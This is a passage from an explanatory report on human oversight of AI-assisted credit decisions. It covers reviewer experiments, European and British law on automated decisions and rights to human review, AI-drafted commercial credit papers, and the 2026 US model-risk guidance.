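| People with the longer file, AI advice and explanations | 3.1% |

Reviewers added nothing to the machine's performance when they had only the longer file or only the explanations. With both, they reconsidered the case and connected facts they had overlooked. For example, the machine relied heavily on online gaming, which is more common among men, so women were at a disadvantage. Reviewers reduced this gap when they reconsidered the cases.

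A low default rate does not by itself show that decisions improved, because reviewers can reduce defaults by refusing more people. Suppose the AI system approves 800 applicants and 5.2% of them, about 42, default. If reviewers refuse another 100, of whom 20 would have defaulted and 80 would have repaid, the default rate also falls to 3.1%. Lu and Zhang report that predictions became more accurate, which makes it less likely that reviewers merely refused more people. Wang and colleagues provide more convincing evidence on this point because they measured correct approvals as well as correct refusals.

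### Loan specialists who did better with less detail

Dreyfuss and Hoong obtained a very different result with 149 American loan officers, underwriters and processors, who had an average of 12 years' experience. In late 2024, each specialist assessed 50 real applications to the lender Home Credit for which the researchers knew the outcomes. The specialists earned 10 cents each time they approved a loan that the borrower repaid on time or refused one that the borrower failed to repay on time.

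They saw eight facts about each application, including the applicant's income, time in their job and three credit scores. The AI system had been trained on records of 300,000 applicants and had access to everything the specialists saw. Each specialist made ten decisions in each of five conditions, for a total of 7,450:

| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
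| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The AI system's estimated probability of repayment | 69.8% |
| Whether that probability was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 66.6% |

Specialists who saw the AI system's exact probability made the correct decision about 70% of the time. Following the system with a 50% cutoff would have been correct 82% of the time, and approving everyone would have been correct 66% of the time. These experienced specialists trusted the system too little, which Dreyfuss and Hoong call automation neglect because people may underweight a score without disliking algorithms.

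The simple message at 50% helped because it made weak advice look stronger. Suppose a specialist thinks an applicant will probably default, and the AI system puts the chance of repayment at 55%. The specialist may disregard such a weak score and refuse. A message that the score is above 50% could mean anything from 51% to 100%, so the specialist is more likely to approve. The message also cut the time spent on each application by about three seconds, or 7%.

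The 50% line suited this experiment because both kinds of mistake cost the specialist 10 cents. In the card example, an increase earns 36 if the customer repays but loses 600 if the customer defaults, so the line should be at a 94% chance of repayment for a customer whose risk does not change with the limit. A bank that used the 50% line would raise far too many limits.

A simple message could also hurt decisions when staff know something the model does not. The specialists had no such knowledge, so following the system more closely could only help on average. Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that this is becoming more common as AI systems get more data. But a BancaMia officer who has visited a restaurant needs to know whether the model's recommendation is a close call, because the visit should carry more weight if it is. Dreyfuss and Hoong's theory allows for such knowledge, but their experiment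 did not test it. They acknowledge that Agarwal and others found no benefit from coarser signals when online participants checked facts.

Specialists with fewer years in the job gained more from the AI's advice. Without it, they were 8 percentage points less accurate than their more experienced colleagues, and the advice closed about half that gap. Dreyfuss and Hoong calculated that tailoring the message to each specialist's past decisions would add another 2.5 points. They registered a second experiment with 200 to 300 loan staff to test this (*Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025).

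### Professionals who oversaw discriminatory advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI system that discriminated. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany in summer 2023, half from banking and half from human resources.

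Each participant chose between two applicants 12 times. The bankers chose borrowers from 528 people who had earlier played a small lending game. Each borrower received a loan worth €4.30, which tripled in value, and could return any amount. The bankers' pay depended on how much one of their chosen borrowers had returned. The human resources staff chose workers for a task that involved adding numbers, and their pay depended on the workers' results.

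Of the participants, 460 had no AI advice, 474 had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" system that used both. The generic system strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one. Even when a system rated one applicant much higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. AI advice did not increase their earnings, although most would have earned significantly more by always following it.

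Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. That describes their overall behaviour well, but the generic system still changed whom they chose. Participants favoured women without AI, no longer did so with the fair system, and discriminated against women with the generic system. The generic system also led them to discriminate against Italians.

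Weak influence can produce this result. Suppose people choose the woman in 53 of every 100 pairs of a man and a woman. If the system leads them to choose the man instead in only six of those pairs, they choose 47 women, and a slight preference for women becomes a slight preference for men. Nobody reviewing a single choice would notice the shift, but portfolio monitoring could detect it. The Centre's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded more broadly that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

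The stakes were tiny, and bankers rarely have to choose between two borrowers. The researchers also interviewed 13 participants, who said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether its advice had been right.

### Whether explanations help

These studies give conflicting answers on whether explanations help reviewers. Wang and colleagues found that explanations helped people who had a lot of information and hurt those who had little. Lu and Zhang also found that explanations worked when people had a lot of information, but not on their own. *Better together* reports that explanations reduced defaults by 2.5 percentage points compared with people who had only the short file, but people can do better than unaided reviewers and still do worse than the machine alone.

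The Joint Research Centre's participants saw pluses and minuses showing how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, yet they largely ignored the advice. Everyone who received AI advice saw these explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have done even worse without them. Dreyfuss and Hoong's specialists improved when they saw less detail about the AI system's estimate, but the researchers did not test explanations of individual scores.

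Differences in how much information reviewers had probably explain much of the conflict. The Centre's participants had six characteristics, and Dreyfuss and Hoong's specialists had eight facts. With so few facts, an explanation mostly repeats what the reviewer can already see and may only make a wrong recommendation more persuasive. When there are 70 facts, an explanation can direct the reviewer to one that the machine has misused.

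Studies disagree on whether people can improve on a machine that has the same information. Dreyfuss and Hoong found that their specialists could not improve on the machine, whereas Lu and Zhang found that people could use their general knowledge to correct it. Lu and Zhang's setting is closer to that of a working lender, but the evidence that explanations help comes from two microlending studies that share two authors. A bank should therefore test explanations on its own files before relying on them.

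### Remedies

Sending only some cases to reviewers has the strongest support. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated those predictions as independent of the information they already had. They concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is best to give a case to either a person or the AI system alone, and only rarely to a person with AI help.

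The override arithmetic also supports this approach. Suppose a bank can pick out 200 of the 1,000 cases, and those 200 contain 30 of the model's 50 errors. Reviewers with the same skills as before would fix nine of those errors and overturn about five correct decisions. That would leave about 46 wrong limits, compared with 50 with no review and about 63 if reviewers saw every case. Review would take 50 hours instead of 250.

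Choosing the right 200 is difficult. At the American car lender, people did worst on complex loans, which are the ones many lenders would send them. Inconsistent reasons, missing data and new customers with short records are more promising grounds for human review than complexity alone.

A borrower's own account of the business may also be worth having a person read, but such accounts are becoming less informative. In an experiment summarised on Lu's page, 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications, some written with AI help. Evaluators approved more good borrowers when 15% to 30% of applicants used AI help. When 60% to 75% did, the applications looked too similar, and the evaluators made less effort and rejected more good borrowers.

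Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. At BancaMia, committees that decided first rarely reversed their decisions after seeing the score. All of Wang and colleagues' evaluators decided first, so the experiment cannot show how much that step contributed. Dreyfuss and Hoong varied whether specialists saw the application or the AI signal first, and whether they gave an estimate before seeing both. Neither made a systematic difference. But these specialists tended to ignore the machine, so judging first might do more for people who follow it too readily. This step would also give a bank the before-and-after record it needs to measure automation bias, and a random sample of cases would be enough to do so.

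A bank could instead show the advice only to the reviewer's manager. In the procurement trial, this made buyers work harder, whereas showing the advice to the buyers themselves made them work less. A credit analyst might likewise prepare a better paper knowing that the committee would compare it with the model's limit. But the managers could themselves defer to the model, and the trial did not involve lending.

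Little direct evidence supports rotating reviewers, and none of the four experiments tested it. Chen and colleagues found that officers in Zhejiang did worse at busy times, which gives some reason to limit long stretches of review. Rotation might also keep reviewers from falling into a habit of agreement, but moving them too often would waste what they had learned about a type of borrower.

Training seems unlikely to solve the problem. Dreyfuss and Hoong interpret earlier research as showing that training rarely cures biases in judgement unless it is very extensive, and that any benefit stays within the subject taught. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recommend changes to the system around the reviewers, including guidelines for overrides, a way for reviewers to justify them, monitoring of outcomes, and data for reviewers on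 their own performance and biases.

Planted errors could supply some of that data. The bank would add files with known mistakes to a reviewer's queue and remove them before any limit took effect. None of the four experiments tested this, so the argument for it is only that it would let a bank measure how well reviewers catch errors. If a reviewer catches 15 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between about 17% and 43%. The bank should also check how often the reviewer overrides correct decisions, since someone who expects planted errors may start to see mistakes in correct decisions. About 950 correct cases would be enough to distinguish a wrongful override rate of 3% from the break-even rate of 1.6%.

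Some of the planted errors should be in cases where the model gives no warning, because the experiments did not test that form of automation bias. Planted errors also give reviewers quick feedback, because the bank can reveal them the same day. Reviewers may otherwise wait a year to learn whether a customer repaid.

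## European law: when a human review counts as a human decision

A bank may doubt whether its reviewers improve on the model's recommendations. In Europe, the quality of their review also matters legally. If a model proposes a customer's limit and an officer approves it without real thought, a court may conclude that no person made the decision. The customer would then have rights that the bank may have assumed did not apply.

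The main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A bank that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

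### A score that counted as a decision

A lender in Germany refused a loan to a woman, known in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a company that scores consumers' creditworthiness. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

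The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse turned down her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that it could, provided the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

Article 22 sets three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person significantly. The CJEU interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. On the third condition, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

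The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, because it had not made a decision. The bank might have to explain its refusal, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so OQ would have been unable to get an explanation of the score from either company.

The CJEU described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the customer never invokes it. A lender therefore needs to know whether one of the exceptions covers its model before any customer complains.

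### An officer who approves nearly every recommendation

Many banks run their own limit models, so the same company produces the score and makes the final decision. The CJEU's argument about a gap in legal protection is weaker here, because the bank has all the information and can explain both. But the court's argument about effects applies just as well, because a customer is in the same position as OQ if a low estimate from the model almost always leads to a refusal.

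The share of recommendations that officers accept is a poor guide to whether this is happening. Suppose two banks each receive 1,000 applications, and each bank's model recommends refusing 200. Officers at each bank override the model 20 times, so they agree with it in 98% of cases. At the first bank, officers use all 20 overrides to approve applicants the model would have refused, so 90% of the model's refusals stand. At the second, they use all 20 to refuse applicants the model would have approved, so all the model's refusals stand. The second bank looks much more like the banks in the Schufa case. The law does not specify whether 90% counts as "almost all".

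Even a very high rate of agreement would not settle whether the review counts as a human decision, because a careful officer may agree with a good model most of the time. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that the outcome in Schufa depended on a factual finding about how banks used the score. The CJEU did not examine what the banks' staff did before refusing credit, and it did not say how much work a person must do for a decision not to count as automated.

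European data protection authorities adopted the best guidance on this question in 2018. Under that guidance, a human review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidance does not bind courts, but a bank can check its own reviews against it. An officer with four minutes per file, no access to the customer's statements and a manager who questions every override would probably meet none of these conditions. An officer who records a view before seeing the model's recommendation would leave much better evidence of a real decision, even if that view usually matched the recommendation.

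It is also unclear which limit decisions are significant enough for the law to apply. Refusing a loan is significant enough, but granting a limit of 2,000 when the customer hoped for 3,000 may not be, although the difference could matter a great deal to someone with no other source of credit. Raising a limit can also do harm, as David Harris's case in Australia showed, but few customers will go to court because they were offered too much credit.

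A bank whose human review doesn't count as a human decision has not necessarily broken the law. It can accept that the decision is automated, rely on one of the exceptions and offer the safeguards. This could take less staff time than having officers sign every decision. If officers spend 15 minutes on each of 100,000 decisions a year, the bank uses 25,000 hours. If instead 20,000 customers are unhappy with the model's decision, 5% of them ask for a review, and a senior officer spends an hour on each request, the bank uses 1,000 hours, and each customer who asks gets four times as much attention. The worst position is to have officers sign everything, call the decisions human and offer no safeguards, because regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover for violating these rights.

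### What reviewers do in German banks

The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin interviewed people involved in lending about how they work with automated systems. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) describes a common traffic-light arrangement. The bank's system combines an outside credit score with its own calculation of default risk, then marks the application green for approval, red for refusal, or yellow for referral to a risk analyst, who makes the final decision.

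Front-desk staff talk to the customer, help with the form and can see the score, but in clear cases they have no power to change the result. A customer who gets a red light has therefore received an automated decision under the 2018 guidelines, even after a long conversation with an employee. Only the yellow cases plainly involve a human decision.

Staff do sometimes work around the system. One adviser recalled parents on parental leave who wanted a mortgage. The adviser had not expected the bank to be able to help, but a caseworker found the application reasonable and said to process it manually. A person could see at once that the parents' low income was temporary, but the system's rules had not allowed for that.

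The interviews also showed that some staff did not know whether the system they worked with used AI or fixed rules, or what its limits were. HIIG warns that such staff may accept recommendations uncritically (automation bias) or question them too much (algorithm aversion).

The interviews support the claim that people can correct some refusals the rules get wrong, but not HIIG's broader conclusion that human judgement is indispensable in lending. HIIG's summary gives no override rates and does not compare the analysts' decisions with later repayments. Staff are also more likely to remember a family they helped than an application they approved with little scrutiny.

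### What the bank has to explain

An officer who does not understand the system will also struggle to explain its decisions, which became a more pressing problem in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found CK's finances too weak. When CK asked why, the agency said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also supplied a score showing very good credit standing, which did not fit the refusal.

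An Austrian court found that this was not enough, but CK had trouble getting the ruling enforced. An expert appointed by another court proposed that the agency disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have had to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year so that CK could check the answer.

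The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of an automated decision. Even if its model is complicated, the company must give a concise and easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles it "actually applied". Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard.

The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For a card limit, a bank might write: "We set your limit at 2,000. Without the missed payment in March, it would have been 3,000. An extra 200 a month in income would not have changed it." This is more useful to most customers than a formula because they can see which fact to dispute and what they could do differently.

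Such an explanation has to cover the decision rule as well as the model. If the customer's estimated risk was low enough for a limit of 3,000 but a fixed rule barred increases after a missed payment, a list of the model's most important factors would be misleading. An officer's explanation would also be misleading if the model set the limit and the officer afterwards wrote down a plausible reason for it, because the bank would not have described the principles it applied.

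Models that read raw transactions make this harder, because changing any single transaction may not change the output of a model like Nubank's nuFormer. A bank could instead test meaningful groups of transactions, such as by removing all cash withdrawals, but it would need to check that the model responds to the pattern described.

Companies can still protect trade secrets, but the CJEU ruled that they must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. A country cannot adopt a general rule, as Austria had, that excludes trade secrets from the right of access.

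The European right depends on how the lender made the decision, so it could cover a disappointing first limit, which an American lender does not have to explain. But a bank can argue that the right does not apply because a person made the decision.

### New rules for consumer credit

That argument no longer works for many new consumer loans. *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the new Consumer Credit Directive, gives borrowers a right to human intervention whenever an assessment of their creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. Unlike Article 22, it applies even when the decision is not solely automated, so the customer is entitled to a review even if a bank officer has already signed the decision.

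Human intervention here means that the customer can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, express their own view, and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects an application must tell the customer that it used automated processing and how to contest the result. A review need not lead to an offer of credit, according to the introduction to the text adopted by the Council of the EU.

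The Directive covers most consumer credit up to €100,000, including cards and overdrafts, but not mortgages or business loans. Several of its other rules affect how a bank can use a limit model:

- **Income and expenses.** The lender must assess the customer's income and expenses, verify them appropriately, and not rely exclusively on credit history. A process like Westpac's, which never asked about income, would fail.
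- **Increases.** Before any significant increase in the total amount of credit, the lender must reassess the customer using updated information.
- **Unsolicited credit.** The lender may not grant credit without the customer's prior request and explicit agreement. The Council of the EU's text gives a one-sided increase in a card or overdraft limit as an example of what countries should ban.
- **Mistaken assessments.** The lender may not cancel or change an agreement to the customer's disadvantage because it assessed them incorrectly, unless the customer knowingly withheld or falsified information.

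The Directive does not define a "significant" increase. Six successive increases of 8% would raise a limit by 59%, though a bank might argue that none was significant by itself. A sensible regulator would look at the total increase since the last full assessment, and a bank would be wise to do the same.

The ban on unsolicited credit would stop a bank from raising limits automatically, but it is weaker than the Australian ban on invitations. European lenders may still advertise and offer credit to existing customers, so a bank could probably write to someone like Harris and suggest that he apply. The bank would then have to verify his income, which was well below the figure on the form he received. It is less clear whether accepting a ready-made offer with one tap counts as a "prior request", which matters to banks that want to raise limits gradually.

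The rule on mistaken assessments may matter most for oversight. A European bank that discovered an error like the one in Commonwealth Bank's overdraft calculator could not cut the affected customers' limits on the grounds that its software had been wrong. Checks before a limit takes effect are therefore more valuable than portfolio monitoring that finds the fault a year later.

EU countries had to pass laws implementing the Directive by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow (2023). In January 2026 the European Commission sent first warnings to 23 countries that had missed the first deadline, and on 1 October it gave 16 of them two more months to pass the laws, according to Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr* (2026). The 16 include France, Spain, Poland, the Netherlands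 and Ireland. Austria was among the 23, according to CNA's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements*. It has since passed a law that applies the rules from 20 November 2026, according to *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), a statement by the Austrian retail association Handelsverband.

The delays matter because a customer generally cannot enforce a directive against a private bank until it is written into national law. Some of the late countries may have passed some of the required rules. In the others, customers still have their rights under the GDPR but may not yet have the directive's broader right to a review.

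Existing accounts are a larger gap because most of the Directive, including the right to human intervention and the ban on unsolicited increases, does not apply to credit agreements that already existed on 20 November 2026. The previous directive, from 2008, still covers these accounts and requires a new assessment before a significant increase. Since people often keep a card for many years, it may be a long time before the new rights cover most of the limits that models adjust.

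### The AI Act's duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk any system that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals or gives them a credit score, except systems that detect fraud. Developers must design such a system so that people can understand its abilities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A bank that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

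The Act names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It requires developers to provide the system in a way that enables overseers to remain aware that they may have this bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations for a person to decide on. Few laws address the problem so directly, but awareness is a modest aim. The evidence that training cures such biases is weak, and the Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A bank could train its officers, let them override the model and document everything, and they could still miss most of the model's mistakes.

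The Act will also give people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision with significant adverse effects, unless other EU law already provides one. This right will apply even when a person makes the final decision.

The EU has postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. This gives banks more time to test their reviewers but delays the protection for borrowers.

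The Act's definition of AI leaves out systems that only follow rules written by people. According to HIIG, banks still mostly use rigid if-then rules to assess creditworthiness, so many of the systems in its study may fall outside the Act. Commonwealth Bank's calculator probably would have fallen outside it too, although its error affected more than 10,000 customers. The GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive cover all automated processing, however simple.

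Companies get much less protection than individuals. The table applies the three laws to typical decisions:

| Decision | Article 22 of the GDPR | Consumer Credit Directive (new agreements) | AI Act (from December 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine-learning model alone refuses a consumer's card | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An officer signs the model's refusal without real review | Probably | Yes | Yes |
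| An officer weighs the model's advice and refuses | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed rules alone refuse a consumer's card | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| A machine-learning model alone refuses a sole trader's business credit line | Yes | No | Yes |
| A model sets a limit for a large company or hedge fund | No | No | No |

Small companies are a borderline case. A bank that lends to a company with one owner often checks the owner's personal credit record too, and that part of the assessment may fall under the AI Act and the GDPR. For a large corporate facility, the bank's reasons for keeping a person in charge have to come from banking supervision and its own interest in avoiding losses.

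### Proposed changes in Brussels and a new law in London

Banks that automate credit limits often rely on the exception for decisions necessary for a contract. The scope of this exception is doubtful, because a loan officer could usually have made the same decision more slowly. The 2018 guidelines set a narrow test of necessity, which includes whether the bank could have used a less intrusive method.

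In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 to make clear that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The customer would keep the right to human intervention. If the EU adopts the change, banks will have less reason to have an officer sign every decision, because openly automating decisions will carry less legal risk.

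The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with looser rules, which took effect in February 2026. A bank no longer needs to fit an automated decision into one of the three exceptions unless the decision uses especially sensitive data, such as health records. It can normally rely on its legitimate interests, a broad legal ground that companies use for much of their other data processing. The bank must still tell the customer about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

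British statute also defines a solely automated decision as one in which no person was meaningfully involved, and anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling produced the result. This is clearer than the EU's wording, but regulators and courts must still decide what counts as "meaningful" in hard cases. An officer who approves nearly everything would face much the same questions in Britain as in the EU, but a British bank would risk less by admitting that its decisions were solely automated.

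### Whether a right to review protects borrowers

The case for a right to review rests on what borrowers know. The parents on leave could explain why their income was low, and a customer whom the bank has confused with someone else will notice the mistake before any reviewer does. Requests also help reviewers find the cases where the model is more likely to be wrong. Suppose the model is wrong in 5% of all cases but in 25% of those that customers contest. If reviewers catch 30% of errors and both kinds of mistake cost the same, reviewing every case breaks even when reviewers wrongly override 1.6% of the model's correct decisions. For contested cases, the break-even rate is 10%. Reviewing only contested cases could therefore be worthwhile even if the same reviewers would do more harm than good by checking every file.

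Sceptics can point out that the Consumer Credit Directive does not require the reviewer to be independent of the first decision or to look at anything new. An officer could open the same file, see the same recommendation and confirm it in two minutes. Experiments give good reason to expect this from some reviewers. In one, a discriminatory system's advice shifted the choices of Italian and German professionals. Such a review may leave the borrower worse off, because the refusal now appears to reflect a person's considered judgement.

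Both effects are likely, and the wording of the law influences which one dominates. Article 22 gives a bank an incentive to add a person before the decision, because this can take the decision outside the rule. That encourages routine sign-offs. The Consumer Credit Directive is better designed for refusals and low limits. It removes most of the incentive to add a person early, because the customer can ask for a review whether or not an officer has signed, and it brings in a person when the borrower has something to add.

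A bank can make these reviews more than a formality by giving them to someone who did not make the first decision and by asking the customer for new information. It should also record how often reviews change the result. If 1,000 reviews a year change nothing, the model may be excellent, but it is more likely that the reviewers are approving its decisions without properly examining them.

Individual requests will never reveal some faults. A customer can't tell from one refusal that a model treats women or foreigners worse than others. HIIG therefore proposes extending Germany's equality law to consumer credit and shifting the burden of proof to lenders accused of discrimination. To show that it had not discriminated, a lender would need results for whole groups of customers.

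## Commercial lending in 2026: AI-drafted credit papers and the United States guidance on models

The European rights to a human review mostly don't cover large companies, but a credit committee usually still decides how much to lend them. According to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), AI tools now score companies and draft loan memos, and banks often adopt these tools without updating their own rules. The committee bases its decision on the loan memo, or credit paper, so software can influence a limit that only people have the authority to approve.

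### What software prepares before the meeting

The furniture manufacturer in the earlier example wanted to raise its facility from 5 million to 8 million. A bank could automate much of the work on such a request. Software can copy figures from the firm's accounts into the bank's standard format, and a statistical model can estimate the probability of default from them. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can turn the figures, that estimate and the relationship manager's notes into a credit paper with a recommendation. After approval, software can check each new set of accounts against the loan's conditions, such as a minimum ratio of cash flow to debt payments, and alert staff to a breach.

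Some of this work is much easier to check than the rest. Anyone can compare a copied figure with the page it came from, or use arithmetic to check whether a borrower has breached a loan condition. A bank can judge a score only over many borrowers. The credit paper is hardest to check, because two good analysts would write it differently. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, points out that generative AI can produce many acceptable outputs, so testing it may take more human judgement than comparing a number with a target.

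Banks' plans go well beyond what they do now. Gibson (2026), in *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI*, reports a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries by the research firm FT Longitude, the software company SAS and Microsoft:

| Statement | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Already use generative AI for decision-making | 82% |
| Already use AI agents, which carry out a series of actions by themselves | 41% |
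| Expect autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031 | 76% |
| Have fully operational, embedded AI governance | 18% |
| Have at least one language model outside formal governance | 92% |

If the answers are accurate, at least 64% of these banks use generative AI in decisions without fully working governance. But SAS sells software for managing risk and Microsoft sells AI, so both benefit if banks believe adoption is universal and controls are lagging. "Use for decision-making" could also mean anything from summarising a company's accounts to drafting every credit paper. UniCredit's head of risk management, Aurelio Maccario, told the survey's researchers that governance means setting boundaries and rules first. That principle is sound, but readers can't tell from it which lending tasks UniCredit has automated.

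Banks described more caution about AI at roundtables that the Bank of England hosted in late 2025. Their risk departments were still wary of it, which may have delayed its use, according to *Summary of AI roundtables* (Bank of England, 2026). Participants disagreed about whether that much caution was good.

### How a draft can shape the committee's decision

Suppose the manufacturer's accounts show 2.4 million of cash flow, and its debt payments at the new limit would be 1.5 million a year. The ratio is 1.6, above the bank's minimum of 1.25. But 0.6 million of the cash came from selling a warehouse, which the firm can't do again. Without the sale, the ratio is 1.2 and the request fails. If the draft reports the 1.6 and omits the sale, it will mislead the committee even if every sentence in it is true.

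The recommendation also affects what the committee discusses. If the paper proposes a limit of 8 million with quarterly reporting, members may spend the meeting on the reporting rather than the amount. A member who would have suggested 6.5 million now has to argue against a finished document.

In experiments, some loan reviewers relied too much on a machine and others too little, so a committee won't necessarily accept a draft's recommendation. Leaving out a fact is more dangerous than making a poor recommendation, because even members who distrust the draft can't take account of something they don't know about, such as a warehouse sale.

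A shared paper also weakens the main advantage of having several people decide. Suppose each of five members would have a 30% chance of noticing the sale if they read the accounts. If they all read them independently, the chance that at least one notices is 83%. If they read only the draft, the bank depends on the analyst who checked it, and the chance falls to 30%, assuming the analyst is as likely to notice as a member. Committee members have similar training and would tend to miss the same things, so the true difference is probably smaller.

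Papers written by people have the same weakness, but with software a relationship manager who wants the loan approved can easily generate more drafts in search of a more favourable one. The FSB warns that small changes to the wording of a request can significantly change a language model's output. If each draft has a 20% chance of omitting an awkward fact, a manager who generates five has a 67% chance of getting at least one that omits it. The bank should therefore keep every draft and the instructions that produced it, and let the committee see them.

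An AI tool can also repeat the same error across the portfolio. If it misses asset sales, it may miss them for every borrower, whereas some analysts would look for them. But a bank that finds the fault can correct it everywhere at once, which is much harder with 50 analysts.

A bank could reduce the risk by linking each figure to its source and asking for a second draft that argues against the loan. It could also have one committee member read the accounts before reading the paper. It could test these steps by giving the committee old cases with one important fact deliberately left out of the draft.

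### A trial with 200 loan officers

*Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, a trial at a commercial bank, may show how lending staff use an AI assistant in real work. The researchers, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and three other universities, planned to train general AI models on the bank's past lending. Under the registered plan, 50 loan officers get one version of the assistant, 50 get another and 100 work without it. Officers with the assistant must upload information about each application.

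Under the plan, officers were to have access from September 2025 to September 2026, and the trial was to end in September 2027. The registry lists it as ongoing and contains no results. The main outcomes are the approval rate and the performance of approved loans, so even the finished trial may show little about how much officers lend.

The researchers will record each stage of the decision to learn whether officers follow the assistant when it is more accurate and ignore it when it is less accurate. The answer will depend on whether officers record their own view before seeing the assistant's, which the plan does not specify.

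The researchers assign the assistant to officers whose staff number ends in an odd digit. That should produce similar groups unless the bank gives out numbers in some pattern, but everyone can easily tell who has the assistant. An officer without it could ask a colleague to run an application through it.

The trial is also small for measuring defaults. Suppose officers approve 80% of the planned 5,000 applications and 4% of those loans default. Even if the researchers combine the two versions of the assistant, the default rate would have to change by about 1.7 percentage points, or over two-fifths, for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The trial is more likely to show clearly how often officers follow the assistant than whether it improves their loans.

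### What American regulators expect of models

On 17 April 2026 American regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve issued the new text, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, jointly with the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It mainly concerns banks with more than \$30 billion in assets.

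The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and fixed rules not based on such theories. A bank should supervise a model more closely if it affects a large part of the business or helps to manage financial risk, and a model that sets credit limits for a whole corporate portfolio would do both.

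The central idea is effective challenge, which is critical review of a model by people with the skill, independence and standing to get it changed. An override, such as a committee member cutting the manufacturer's limit to 6.5 million, changes one limit, but an expert who shows that the model treats one-off sales as regular income and gets it rebuilt changes every later limit. Standing is easy to neglect, and Credit Suisse's credit risk staff had too little of it to get Archegos's limits enforced.

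Banks should generally validate a model before they first use it. Validation starts with conceptual soundness, or whether the design, assumptions and choice of data make sense. Outcomes analysis then compares the model's estimates with what happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it should consider restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

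Outcomes analysis is difficult in corporate lending because few companies default. Suppose a model gives 200 companies a 1% probability of default in a year, but the true figure is 2%. The bank should expect four defaults instead of two, but it still has a 24% chance of seeing two or fewer, which would make the model look accurate or even too cautious. The guidance mentions comparing a model with other models as another form of validation. The FSB considers such comparisons especially helpful when there are few outcomes, and most helpful when the second model uses different data or methods.

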